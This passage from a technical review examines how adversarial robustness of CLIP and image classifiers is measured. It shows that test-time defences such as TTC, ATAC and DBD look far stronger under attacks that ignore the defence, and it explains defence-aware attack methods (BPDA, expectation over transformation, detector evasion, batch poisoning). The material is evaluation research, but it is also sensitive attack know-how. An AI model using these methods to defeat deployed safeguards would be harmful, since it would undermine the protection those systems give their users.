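|---|---|---|
| base model alone | base model | 49.3% |
| base model with AID-purifier | base model, then transferred | 56.0% |
| base model with AID-purifier | the whole system | 43.8% |

AID-purifier appears to add 6.7 points under the transferred attack but removes 5.5 under the direct attack. An attacker can use either, so the lower figure is the better estimate, and a deployer who expects informed attackers should switch the purifier off. One likely reason for the loss is that the purifier changes the image again after the attacker has used up the perturbation budget, and an attacker who can predict this second change can exploit it.

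The size of the error also varies. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the base model scored 10.5%. With AID-purifier added, it scored 62.0% under the transferred attack and 29.1% under the direct attack. Here the purifier does help, but by 18.6 points instead of 51.5. Croce and colleagues add that ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40% on this dataset, so most of the gain makes up for a poor base model.

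### Whether the attacker may know the defence

Most papers on CLIP compute attacks on TeCoA or FARE directly, but compute attacks on test-time defences using undefended CLIP. Sheng and colleagues, who developed R-TPT, justify this treatment of test-time defences by arguing that attackers rely on open-source models and don't know which algorithm the victim runs. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) makes the same assumption, because CLIP's weights are public while deployers usually run their defences privately. The assumption is reasonable for some attackers, since a firm that classifies pictures on its own server need not publish how it processes them before CLIP receives them.

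The objection is that secrecy is then a resource, and only one side of the table receives it. A firm could keep its fine-tuned weights private just as easily as its purification code. An attacker with nothing but public CLIP would have to attack both systems through public CLIP. An attacker who has somehow obtained the TeCoA weights from the firm's server might well have obtained the TTC code too. There are two consistent ways to run the comparison, and the usual one is a mixture:

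| What the attacker knows | Attack on the fine-tuned model | Attack on the test-time defence |
|---|---|---|
| only public CLIP | computed on plain CLIP, transferred | computed on plain CLIP, transferred |
| everything the deployer runs | computed on the fine-tuned weights | computed on the whole defence |
| the usual mixture | computed on the fine-tuned weights | computed on plain CLIP, transferred |

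TTC's lead over TeCoA, 39.17% to 26.54%, comes from the last row. That comparison is legitimate if the deployer would use TeCoA's public checkpoint but keep its use of TTC secret. However, TTC, R-TPT and Liu and colleagues' defence all have public code with default settings, so the deployer would be hiding only which of a few published methods it chose.

Secrecy also doesn't stop an attacker who can send pictures to the system and see its answers. Anti-adversary, for example, had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%. Croce and colleagues attacked it with RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label and needs no knowledge of the defence or the model's weights. With up to 10,000 queries per picture, RayS reduced robust accuracy to 66.6%, the same as the base model's score under that attack.

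Still, hiding the defence has some value. When Liu and colleagues optimised an attack against their defence on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, plain CLIP classified 81.05% of the resulting pictures correctly. So an attacker who prepares for the wrong system may achieve very little. But a determined attacker could optimise one perturbation against several likely systems at once, and a deployer who relies on secrecy would want to know how well that works.

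### When the fine-tuned model gets the easy attack

The same mistake can favour the training-time method. If an experimenter computes one set of adversarial images on plain CLIP and tests every model in the table on them, the attack on a fine-tuned model uses plain CLIP's weights instead of that model's own. The fine-tuned model's robust accuracy then comes out almost equal to its clean accuracy.

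Nie and colleagues' scores for TeCoA, which fell by little more than one point under AutoAttack at 4/255, are probably an example of this. In Liu and colleagues' tests, on partly different datasets, the average score of a TeCoA model fine-tuned on ImageNet fell from 32.8% to 11.4% under PGD at the same budget. If Nie and colleagues did transfer the attack to every model, their table consistently compares two secret defences (the first row above) and only needs to be labelled that way.

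Equal scores can also indicate a mistake. In Sheng and colleagues' main results, every method's robust accuracy on a dataset of aircraft photographs exactly equals its clean accuracy. Even undefended CLIP scores 15.7% on both, although it scores 0.0% under attack on five of the other seven datasets. Liu and colleagues report 0.0% for CLIP under attack on the same dataset. Someone probably copied the clean accuracies into the robust column, and the error slightly raises every average in the table.

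A reader can check for this by dividing robust by clean accuracy for each fine-tuned model. A ratio above about 95% at 4/255 is a reason to ask which weights the experimenter attacked. The model may really be that robust, but the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection keeps only about 80% of its clean accuracy at 8/255, after years of work on that benchmark.

### Nine defences, attacked again

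Croce and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the defence and all its networks but cannot predict its random numbers. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with the original claims. All the tests use 8/255 except the one for closed-loop control, which uses 2/255.

| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Base model | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | −1.7 |
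| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | +5.6 |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 |
| Self-supervised purification (Shi) | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 |
| Purifier of Qian and co-authors | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | +4.9 |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 |
| Reversal with natural supervision (Mao) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 |
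| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | +33.7 |

The closed-loop control paper claimed about 50%, but its trained models were not public, so the 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' own reproduction of the original test.

Every defence lost between 4.7 and 52.5 points of accuracy. The base-model column shows that none of the five defences that ran on already robust classifiers improved them. The other four improved the weak classifiers they started from. The best of these, ADP, had the second-highest reported accuracy of the nine defences, but it finished at 33.7%, below all the robust classifiers without any defence.

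These tests date from 2022 and cover small CIFAR-10 classifiers. Since then, DiffPure has gone through a similar re-evaluation, and Kulkarni and Weng have reported an average gain of 1.5 points under defence-aware attacks. The 2022 study therefore does not prove that test-time defences must fail, but it does show that a gain of a few points under a transferred attack is weak evidence of any real gain.

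### How to attack a moving target

For a fixed network, standard software computes the exact gradient that PGD needs. A test-time defence can interfere with this computation in several ways, each with a known remedy.

**Gradient approximation.** Suppose the defence turns picture $x$ into $g(x)$ and the classifier $f$ then labels the result. Some defences contain steps with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others run so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker can run the defence normally to get $z=g(x)$, but pretend when computing the gradient that $g$ had left the picture unchanged:

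$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This method is called BPDA. It tends to work when the defence changes the picture only slightly, because changing a pixel before the defence then has roughly the same effect as changing it afterwards.

Closed-loop control adjusts the network's internal activations for each picture, and its designers had argued that an attack that took the defence into account was infeasible. Croce and colleagues took the gradient of only the last pass through the network, after the adjustment, and ignored how the adjustment depends on the picture. With 20 steps of PGD, this rough gradient lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a better version of PGD lowered it to 5.6%.

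The approximation can be improved. Shi and co-authors' purifier produces a series of intermediate images before the final one. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all of them, so that the attack pushed the whole series towards a wrong answer. But an approximation is a poor choice when the exact gradient is available. ADP's designers had used BPDA, although ADP consists only of ordinary network passes that software can differentiate. The 33.7% comes from exact gradients and heavier averaging.

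**Averaging over randomness.** A defence that adds fresh noise gives a different gradient each time, and a perturbation that works for one draw of the noise may fail on the next. The attacker therefore averages over $K$ runs with different random draws $r_k$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x,r_k)),y\big)$$

This is called expectation over transformation (EoT). For ADP, Croce and colleagues used 200 runs for each of ten attack steps, or 2,000 runs of the defence per image. An evaluator with little computing power will be tempted to use fewer, which would make the defence look more robust than it is.

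Fixing the random numbers separates the effect of the defence's noise from the effect of its optimisation. Mao and co-authors' defence scored 58.4% with its randomness and 56.4% with the random numbers fixed, while the base model scored 59.4%. The optimisation alone lowered the score by three percentage points, and the randomness raised it by two.

**Failed attacks must be transferred too.** Evaluators often run AutoAttack on the base model and feed its output to the defended one. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture if it finds no adversarial example or if the model already misclassified the picture. AutoAttack failed against SODEF's base model on 53.9% of 1,000 pictures. At least 539 of the pictures passed to SODEF were therefore unmodified, and SODEF scored 60.9%.

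A perturbation that almost fools the base model may well fool the defended one, since the defence slightly changes the picture or the features. When Croce and colleagues kept the most damaging perturbation for every picture, whether or not it succeeded, SODEF's score dropped from 60.9% to 52.2%, without any need for gradients through SODEF. The same correction lowered the score of Mao and co-authors' defence from 67.0% to 63.9%, before any defence-aware attack.

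Croce and colleagues turn these lessons into recommendations:

1. Transfer attacks from the base model and from other public models, and include the unsuccessful perturbations.
2. Run black-box attacks on the base model and on the defended one, with at least one attack that uses scores and one that uses only the predicted label. The defended model should do better.
3. Attack the full defence with exact gradients wherever possible, using several losses and restarts.
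4. Where exact gradients fail, try several approximations.
5. Average over any randomness, or fix it.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it beats the attacks that ignore the defence.

The last check would have caught several of the original claims. In the AID-purifier paper, the paper's own defence-aware attack was no more effective than the transferred one. A defence-aware attacker can always use the transferred attack, so this result shows that the new attack is badly built. Two similar warning signs are a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, as in Shi and co-authors' results, and PGD beating AutoAttack, as in the Hedge Defense results.

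Attacking two methods equally hard can therefore require different attacks. AutoAttack is adequate for most fixed networks, but the most effective attack differed among the nine test-time defences. The practical standard is to run several suitable attacks on each method and count a picture as robustly classified only if the method classifies it correctly under all of them. For one version of Hedge Defense, robust accuracy was 54.1% under the attack transferred from the base model, 45.8% under an attack computed through a shortened version of the defence, and 45.2% under the two combined, compared with 45.0% for the base model. This standard still favours test-time defences somewhat, because evaluators have had far more practice at breaking fixed networks.

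### Attacks that give away the label

Two recent defences for CLIP report higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) reports 80.94% under attack and 60.20% on clean images, averaged over 13 datasets. Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD), by Liu and colleagues, reaches 93.8% under attack and 67.8% on clean images, on ten datasets with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Both tests use PGD at 4/255, computed on plain CLIP.

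Both figures are higher than clean accuracy, so neither can be a robust accuracy in the strict sense. Strict robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the perturbation budget always allows leaving the input unchanged.

The explanation lies in how the attack uses the correct label. PGD moves the picture's embedding away from the text embedding of the true class, so the direction of the movement carries information about which class that is. DBD recovers the direction as follows:

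1. Make 31 altered copies of the picture by cropping, compressing, blurring or adding noise, and keep the 16 on which CLIP is most confident.
2. Compute the average displacement $\bar d$ from the original embedding $f_0$ to the embeddings of the copies.
3. Score how well the individual displacements agree in direction. They agree strongly for attacked pictures, because every alteration partly undoes the attack, and are scattered for clean ones.
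4. If the score is above 0.8, replace the embedding with $f_0+2.5\,\bar d$. Otherwise use $f_0+\bar d$, which is the average of the copies.

The factor of 2.5 makes DBD overshoot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph shows a Boeing 737-700, but CLIP gives that class a similarity of 0.30 and the 737-800 a similarity of 0.31, so it is wrong before any attack. PGD lowers the true class to 0.10 and raises the other to 0.33. The altered copies average 0.20 and 0.32, so the displacement is +0.10 for the true class and −0.01 for the other. Multiplying by 2.5 gives $0.10+0.25=0.35$ for the 737-700 and $0.33-0.025=0.305$ for the 737-800, so CLIP with DBD classifies the attacked photograph correctly even though CLIP misclassified the original.

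Liu and colleagues divided the pictures according to whether CLIP had classified them correctly before the attack. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, CLIP had classified 73.0% of the pictures correctly. After the attack, DBD classified 99.11% of those correctly, which contributes 72.4 points to its score. It also classified 93.08% of the other pictures correctly, which contributes another 25.1 points and brings the total to the published 97.5%. An attacker gains nothing by altering a picture that CLIP already gets wrong, so only the first 72.4 points could count as robustness.

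Su and Balogh's method, ATAC, works on the same principle with five altered copies. To investigate the effect, they ran several attacks on plain CLIP and passed the results to ATAC. ATAC's clean accuracy averages 58.1% on the six datasets in this experiment.

| Attack, computed on plain CLIP | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD away from the true label, 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| the same, with a budget of 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
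| PGD that stops as soon as CLIP is wrong | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.21% | 35.44% |
| PGD away from the original embedding, no label | 10.04% | 37.51% |

Giving the attacker 32 times the budget raised ATAC's accuracy, although true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the budget grows. The attack towards a wrong class is the most informative, because it lowers plain CLIP's accuracy almost as much as the first attack does and more than halves ATAC's score. ATAC's 35.44% is close to the 32.6% that R-TPT reaches on the same datasets, though R-TPT's figure is for the ordinary PGD attack. Su and Balogh chose these attacks to probe ATAC, but computed every perturbation on plain CLIP, without accounting for ATAC's correction.

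In a different control, Liu and colleagues replaced the true label in the attack with CLIP's own prediction on the clean picture. On six datasets, DBD's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 66.8%, just below CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%. The paper gives the budget of this control as 4/255 in one place and 1/255 in another. They interpret the effect as showing that adversarial perturbations contain information about the correct class, which is a real finding. The 93.8% therefore measures how well DBD can recover the correct label from a perturbation computed from that label, so the 66.8% is a better estimate of its accuracy against an attacker who ignores the defence.

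An attacker can realistically use the true label, since someone who alters a photograph of a dog knows that it shows a dog. But a sensible attacker would not alter pictures that CLIP already misclassifies, and would switch to a different attack if the label leaked. An evaluator can remove most of the inflation by counting a picture as robustly classified only if the defended model gets it right both with and without the attack, and by adding an attack towards a wrong class.

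### Defence-aware tests of the CLIP defences

ATAC and DBD also come with defence-aware tests. Su and Balogh wrote two attacks for ATAC. The stronger one makes the embeddings of the altered copies drift in the same direction, so that ATAC applies its correction. It also raises the loss of the whole system, so that the correction leads to a wrong class. The weaker one is designed to keep the drifts scattered, so that ATAC doesn't correct the picture.

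They also attacked TTC. Xing and colleagues had outlined how to do this by including the counterattack in the attacker's objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\Big(f\big(x+\delta+c(x+\delta)\big),\,y\Big)$$

Here, $c(x+\delta)$ is the counterattack that TTC would compute for the attacked picture, and the attacker approximates it with a single step. The more successful of Su and Balogh's two attacks on TTC searches for a perturbation for which the counterattack hardly moves the embedding.

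Su and Balogh report these results separately from their scores for fine-tuned models. The table shows both for the six datasets that the two experiments share. TeCoA and PMG-AFT are the versions fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet at 4/255, and every attack has a budget of 4/255. The averages are calculated from the results for individual datasets and differ slightly from those printed in the paper.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack on plain CLIP | Attack on the deployed system |
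|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.5% | not reported | 6.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1% | not reported | 7.6% |
| TTC | 54.7% | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| ATAC | 57.3% | 79.7% | 7.7% |

The usual comparison is between the third column for TTC and ATAC and the fourth column for TeCoA and PMG-AFT. TTC then leads TeCoA by almost 10 points and ATAC leads it by 73. If we use the fourth column for all four methods, TTC trails TeCoA by nearly 6 points, and ATAC is level with the fine-tuned models. ATAC still looks strong, because it matches their robustness and has far higher clean accuracy. But 7.7% is little protection, and a better attack could lower it. All the defence-aware scores are multiples of 1/240, so Su and Balogh probably tested 240 images per dataset, which is too few to distinguish 7.7% from 6.8%.

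DBD also loses its lead over TeCoA when the attack accounts for the defence. On Caltech101, with the small ResNet50 version of CLIP and ten steps of PGD at 1/255, DBD scored 98.7% against the defence-unaware attack and TeCoA scored 64.1%. When Liu and colleagues approximated the gradient through DBD and averaged over its random alterations, DBD fell to 50.79%, more than 13 points behind TeCoA. DBD's clean accuracy is still higher, at 90.1% against 78.2%. With 100 steps at 4/255 on ViT-B/16, DBD scored only 1.29%.

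Liu and colleagues point out that about 81% of the pictures from this last attack still exceeded DBD's threshold for suspicious pictures, so a deployer could at least detect them. That is a fair point against this attack, but its objective did not reward avoiding detection. An attacker who faced a detector would add the detection score to the objective. A defence that rejects suspicious pictures also needs its own evaluation, which should report how many clean pictures it rejects by mistake.

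*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines this weakness in six recent test-time defences for CLIP. It finds that simple defence-aware attacks defeat them, so their published robustness is substantially overestimated. It traces the failures to a common design. Each defence computes a measurement that should differ between clean and attacked pictures, and uses it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction. The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD, produces adversarial pictures that break the assumed difference. It avoids computing full gradients through the defence and can be combined with existing attacks. Across 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of various defences.

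The same criticism applies to many methods. TTC measures how far random noise moves the embedding, CSR compares the picture with a blurred copy, TTP looks at the effect of an added border, and ATAC and DBD measure the agreement between altered copies. Each measurement was chosen by looking at pictures from ordinary attacks, and an informed attacker need not produce such pictures. R-TPT has no measurement-based switch, but its weighting relies on a similar assumption, that the attacked original will be an outlier among its copies. Until someone tests one of these defences against an attacker who knows how it works, its published score applies only to uninformed attackers.

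### Who knows the attack budget

Results depend on what the defender knows about the attack as well as what the attacker knows about the defence. Against a 4/255 attack, the PMG-AFT model that Xing and colleagues fine-tuned at 1/255 averages 7.03% accuracy over 16 datasets, and the one they fine-tuned at 4/255 averages 10.70%. The larger training budget lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points. A trainer who knows the test budget can pick the better model for it instead of guessing.

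Test-time defences have settings that do the same job. Xing and colleagues ran TTC with two counterattack steps against the 1/255 attack and with five against the 4/255 attack, because stronger attacks take more steps to undo. The change also affects clean pictures:

| Setting of TTC | Attack budget in the test | Robust, 16 datasets | Clean, 16 datasets | Clean, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1/255 | 39.17% | 59.75% | 49.39% |
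| 5 steps | 4/255 | 20.63% | 55.99% | 34.00% |

A deployer must choose the number of steps before knowing whether anyone will attack, or how strongly. Using five steps lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures by more than 15 points. Xing and colleagues list this among TTC's limitations and recommend no more than three steps when the attack strength is unknown. A table that combined the 59.75% from the first row with the 20.63% from the second would report results that nobody could get from a single deployed system.

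Some defenders know the type of attack as well as its budget. When Liu and colleagues tested DBD against attacks other than PGD, they lowered its detection threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. For the single-step attack FGSM, they also doubled the factor that controls the overshoot, from 2.5 to 5. A deployer would have to recognise the type of attack in advance to benefit from these settings, whereas TeCoA's weights stay the same whatever the attack.

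Both defences should therefore be tuned with the same information about the attack budget. If TTC's number of steps may be adjusted to the test budget, the comparison should use the TeCoA checkpoint fine-tuned at that budget, as Xing and colleagues do in their 4/255 results. If neither defence may be tuned to the budget, the experimenter fixes one TeCoA checkpoint and one TTC setting, such as three steps, and attacks both at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The second design suits most deployers better because they won't know an attacker's budget in advance. It also shows whether a defence is accurate only when its settings happen to match the attack.

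## Accounting for test batches and for tuning

Comparison tables rarely list two resources that can change the ranking of methods: the batch of unlabelled test images that a method may use before making predictions, and the labelled data that researchers use to choose its settings.

### What a batch is worth under blur and noise

The value of a test batch is easiest to see with natural shifts, changes such as blur, noise or fog that nobody introduces on purpose. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature $z$:

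$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. After training, the layer normally keeps using the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ computed from the training pictures, which may be wrong for shifted data.

Suppose a feature had mean 10 and standard deviation 4 in training, and fog lowers these to 6 and 2. A response of 14, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 8 in fog. Normalizing 8 with the stored training statistics gives $(8-10)/4=-0.5$, which looks like a weak response. Normalizing it with statistics from foggy pictures gives $(8-6)/2=+1$, the same value as on a clear day.

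Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation*, mixed the old and new statistics:

$$\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

The batch has $n$ images, and $N$ sets how much weight the training statistics keep. With $N=16$ and a batch of 16, the training and batch statistics count equally. The same weights apply to the mean and the variance. The method uses no labels and no gradient steps.

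They tested it on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet test pictures with added blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions. Its score, mean corruption error, is an error rate scaled against an older network, so lower is better. These are their results for two networks with the ResNet-50 architecture:

| Training | Training statistics | Statistics from corrupted test pictures |
|---|---|---|
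| ordinary | 76.7% | 62.2% |
| with heavily altered pictures (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 53.6% | 45.4% |

The robustly trained network leads the ordinary one by 23.1 points when neither adapts to the test images, and by 16.8 when both do. If only the ordinary network adapts, the lead shrinks to 8.6 points, and a reader would badly underrate the training method. Schneider and colleagues found that adaptation helped across 25 models, and they advise including adapted scores with any results on corruptions.

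Tent, which Dequan Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021, goes a step further. It re-estimates the statistics and then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one class, and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. Tent takes one gradient step per batch and does not change any other weights. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network's error fell from 40.8% to 17.3% with re-estimated statistics alone, and to 14.3% with Tent. Re-estimating the statistics therefore accounts for 23.5 points of Tent's 26.5-point reduction in error.

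Tent can also reverse a ranking. On ImageNet-C, an ordinary network with Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for a network trained on adversarially chosen noise. But the noise-trained network never had access to the corrupted pictures. The simpler way to correct for this is to run Tent on the noise-trained network as well. An experimenter can also give the training-time method the same unlabelled pictures before deployment. FARE could fine-tune on them directly, since its loss needs no labels, and the non-robust teacher method already trains on unlabelled target pictures. Tent is usually scored on the pictures it adapts to, so the fine-tuned model should also be scored on the pictures it was tuned on, or else both should be scored on new ones.

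Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer, which normalises each picture separately, so they have no batch statistics to replace. Some methods for CLIP still use batches, for example to estimate which classes are common.

### Small, sorted and lopsided batches

Experimenters usually shuffle the test set, so each batch contains a mixture of classes. In real use, pictures often don't arrive in such mixed batches. A wildlife camera may record the same herd for an hour, and a photo service may receive one picture at a time.

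Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature responds to fur, with a value of 4 for dogs and 0 for lorries. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 2, so after the layer subtracts the mean, dogs have +2 and lorries −2. In a batch of only dogs, the mean is 4, so every dog gets 0 and the layer has removed the feature that identified them. A very small batch causes a different problem, because a few pictures give a noisy estimate of the mean and variance.

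Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that adaptation can fail or even do harm when batches are small, distribution shifts are mixed or the class order is uneven. They identified batch normalisation as a main cause and found that networks with layer or group normalisation adapt more stably.

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used its TTAB benchmark to test ten adaptation methods under a common protocol. None handled every common kind of shift, even with the best settings. The gains also depended strongly on the model being adapted, which is a further reason to test adaptation on both the ordinary and the robust model.

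The make-up of test batches also affects methods that adapt CLIP. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues varied the number of classes in each batch and also sent batches in a non-random order. Existing methods improved CLIP's original zero-shot accuracy when the batches were favourable, but often reduced it in these tests.

A table should therefore include the batch size, the order of the pictures, and whether the method keeps its changes from one batch to the next. Running each method on shuffled pictures, on pictures sorted by class and on single pictures would cover most deployments. Someone who classifies an archive overnight can shuffle it first and rely on the shuffled result, but anyone who must answer each request immediately needs the single-picture result.

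### Defences that learn from an attacked batch

Some adversarial defences use the test batch in the same way. DENT applies Tent's idea to attacked images. It adjusts only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, taking six gradient steps to minimise an objective that combines entropy with a second term that encourages varied predictions. It then restores the original weights before the next batch.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, set out rules for testing such defences:

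1. The defender trains a base model on labelled data.
2. The attacker receives a clean test batch and perturbs every picture within the budget. The attacker knows the base model and the defence procedure.
3. The defender receives the perturbed pictures without labels and produces an updated model.
4. A referee measures the updated model's accuracy on those same pictures.

The defender may draw new random numbers in step 3, which the attacker cannot know. The harder problem is that the final model does not exist yet, and changing the pictures changes the model.

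An attacker can simulate the defence by perturbing the batch to fool the current model, running the defence on the result, attacking the updated model, and repeating. Chen and colleagues found this attack weak because a batch that fools the current model may not fool the next one. Their Greedy Model Space Attack instead looks for perturbations that fool all the models from earlier rounds at once, since these are more likely to fool the final model too.

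The table compares four batch or test-time learning defences on CIFAR-10. The third column gives each defence's score on images that AutoAttack generated against a fixed model, and the last column gives its lowest score under any attack in the study.

| Defence | Comparison model under AutoAttack | Defence, transferred AutoAttack | Defence, most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENT on Carmon and colleagues' model | 57.3% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
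| RMC on an adversarially trained model | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DANN, starting from ordinary training | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining for each batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

The DENT paper claimed gains of more than 20 points, based on running AutoAttack on the defended model. When Chen and colleagues ran that test, it gave 80.1% for the model in the first row. They then used PGD with losses that reward confident mistakes, probably because DENT can easily reverse low-confidence ones. Across seven adversarially trained models, DENT's gain over the base model ranged from −0.6 to +2.4 points. The tests used 1,000 images, so the largest gain is about 24 images.

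RMC uses labelled data at test time but does not need a large batch. For each incoming image, it fine-tunes the model on the most similar examples from a stored, adversarially augmented training set. A resource table should list this stored set and its labels. RMC raised clean accuracy from 83.2% to 90.9%, but lowered robust accuracy by almost five points under the most effective attack.

DANN, a method from research on natural shifts, trains a new network on the labelled training data and the unlabelled test batch together. It still scored 54.0% under an attack that simulated the defence round by round, and only the attack on all earlier models brought it down to 5.5%. Adversarial retraining scored 58.6% under the simpler attack, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have placed DANN less than five points behind.

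### What retraining with fresh randomness adds

Adversarial retraining is the exception among the four. The defender waits for the batch, then trains a new robust model with new random numbers. To test this, Chen and colleagues let the attacker train ten robust models and perturb the batch to fool all of them. The defender then trained another robust model from scratch. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 8.8 points higher than for the fixed model, and clean accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.5%. On MNIST, robust accuracy rose from 86.6% to 94.3%.

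Most of this gain may come from keeping the retrained model's weights secret rather than from learning from the batch. The attack on the fixed model uses that model's own weights, while the attack on the retrained model can only use the weights of ten similar models. A useful control would be to train one model in secret, keep it for all batches, and attack it through the same ten models. If it also scored about 54%, hiding the weights would account for the whole gain.

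Retraining could still be worthwhile in that case. An attacker who probes a secret model for long enough can learn how to fool it, but would have to start again after every retraining. Retraining should then be compared with another way of keeping weights secret, such as choosing at random from a stock of robust models.

The order of the pictures also matters. Chen and colleagues mostly tested batches in their natural order, as earlier papers had done. An attacker could instead collect many pictures, choose which to group together, and send the most harmful batches. Chen and colleagues report that DENT breaks down completely under such an attack.

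Attackers don't need to control the whole batch either. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), Wu, Jia and colleagues added a small share of malicious pictures to a batch and made adapted models misclassify other people's unaltered pictures. A fixed model doesn't have this weakness, because its prediction for one picture doesn't depend on the others. Tests of a batch defence should therefore include batches that mix attacked and unaltered pictures, and score the two groups separately.

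### One threshold and eight different results

Tuning can affect a result as much as a batch does, and TTC's threshold is a good example. A higher threshold triggers more counterattacks, on clean and attacked pictures alike. Xing and colleagues report these averages over 16 datasets, with PGD at 1/255 computed on plain CLIP:

| Threshold | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.56% | 61.63% |
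| 0.10 | 18.14% | 61.46% |
| 0.15 | 31.84% | 61.00% |
| **0.20 (default)** | **39.17%** | **59.75%** |
| 0.25 | 42.62% | 57.31% |
| 0.30 | 43.89% | 54.18% |
| 0.35 | 44.35% | 50.67% |
| 0.40 | 44.52% | 47.75% |

TTC's weights and procedure are the same in every row, but its robust accuracy varies by 40 points depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.10 it scores below FARE, TeCoA and PMG-AFT, which reach between 20% and 29%, but at 0.15 it beats all three. A simple baseline in the same experiment, which averages CLIP's output over nine flipped and cropped copies of each image, scores 33.28%. TTC needs a threshold of about 0.2 to beat it.

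No row is best for everybody. If a share $p$ of the incoming pictures is attacked, with robust accuracy $R$ and clean accuracy $C$, expected accuracy is

$$pR+(1-p)C$$

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 gains 21.03 points on attacked pictures and loses 1.71 on clean ones, so it is a net gain when more than about 8% of pictures are attacked. Going from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 5.35 points and loses 12.00, so it is a net gain only above 69%. This calculation treats the attacks as fixed, whereas a real attacker would respond to the setting, but it shows how a deployer can choose a row.

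Comparing methods at equal clean accuracy removes some of the arbitrariness of choosing a threshold. FARE has a clean accuracy of 51.02%. At a threshold of 0.35, TTC has nearly the same clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 44.35%, more than 24 points above FARE's. At its default threshold, TTC's lead is smaller in robust accuracy but large in clean accuracy. At any threshold, however, this evaluation overstates TTC's robustness, because the attack does not take the defence into account.

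### Which data may set the threshold

If an experimenter picks the threshold by looking at robust accuracy on the test datasets, the method has used the labels in those datasets. Xing and colleagues, who selected a threshold of 0.2 on clean images, point out that the choice depends only on how clean images respond to random noise, not on the attack. A deployer could follow the same principle without labels, for instance by choosing a threshold that 95% of clean images exceed.

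The deployer would still need suitable clean pictures, because the threshold's effect varies between datasets. When TTC does not counterattack, it returns the picture with only random noise added. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, TTC and random noise alone both score 81.18%, so the default threshold probably triggers almost no unnecessary counterattacks. The two scores also match on four other datasets, but on ImageNet random noise alone scores 59.34% and TTC scores 49.39%. A few hundred unlabelled ImageNet pictures would have shown how often TTC would counterattack clean pictures, but not how much this would reduce accuracy.

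The gains from tuning vary just as much. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy from 28.75% to 52.36% on CIFAR-10, but by little more than one point on a dataset of pet photographs. Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset using its attacked, labelled test images would therefore give TTC an advantage that the baselines in the table lack.

Choosing a checkpoint raises the same problem for training-time methods, because fine-tuning produces many versions of a model and someone has to decide which one to test. Xing and colleagues held out a tenth of Tiny-ImageNet's training pictures for evaluation and did not consult the 16 downstream datasets, which they describe as a departure from the original implementations. This is the right control for a claim that robustness carries over to unseen tasks. A fair comparison also has to fix preprocessing in advance. Xing and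 colleagues found that the way pictures are resized and prepared strongly affects the fine-tuned models on three datasets, and they used CLIP's recommended method throughout.

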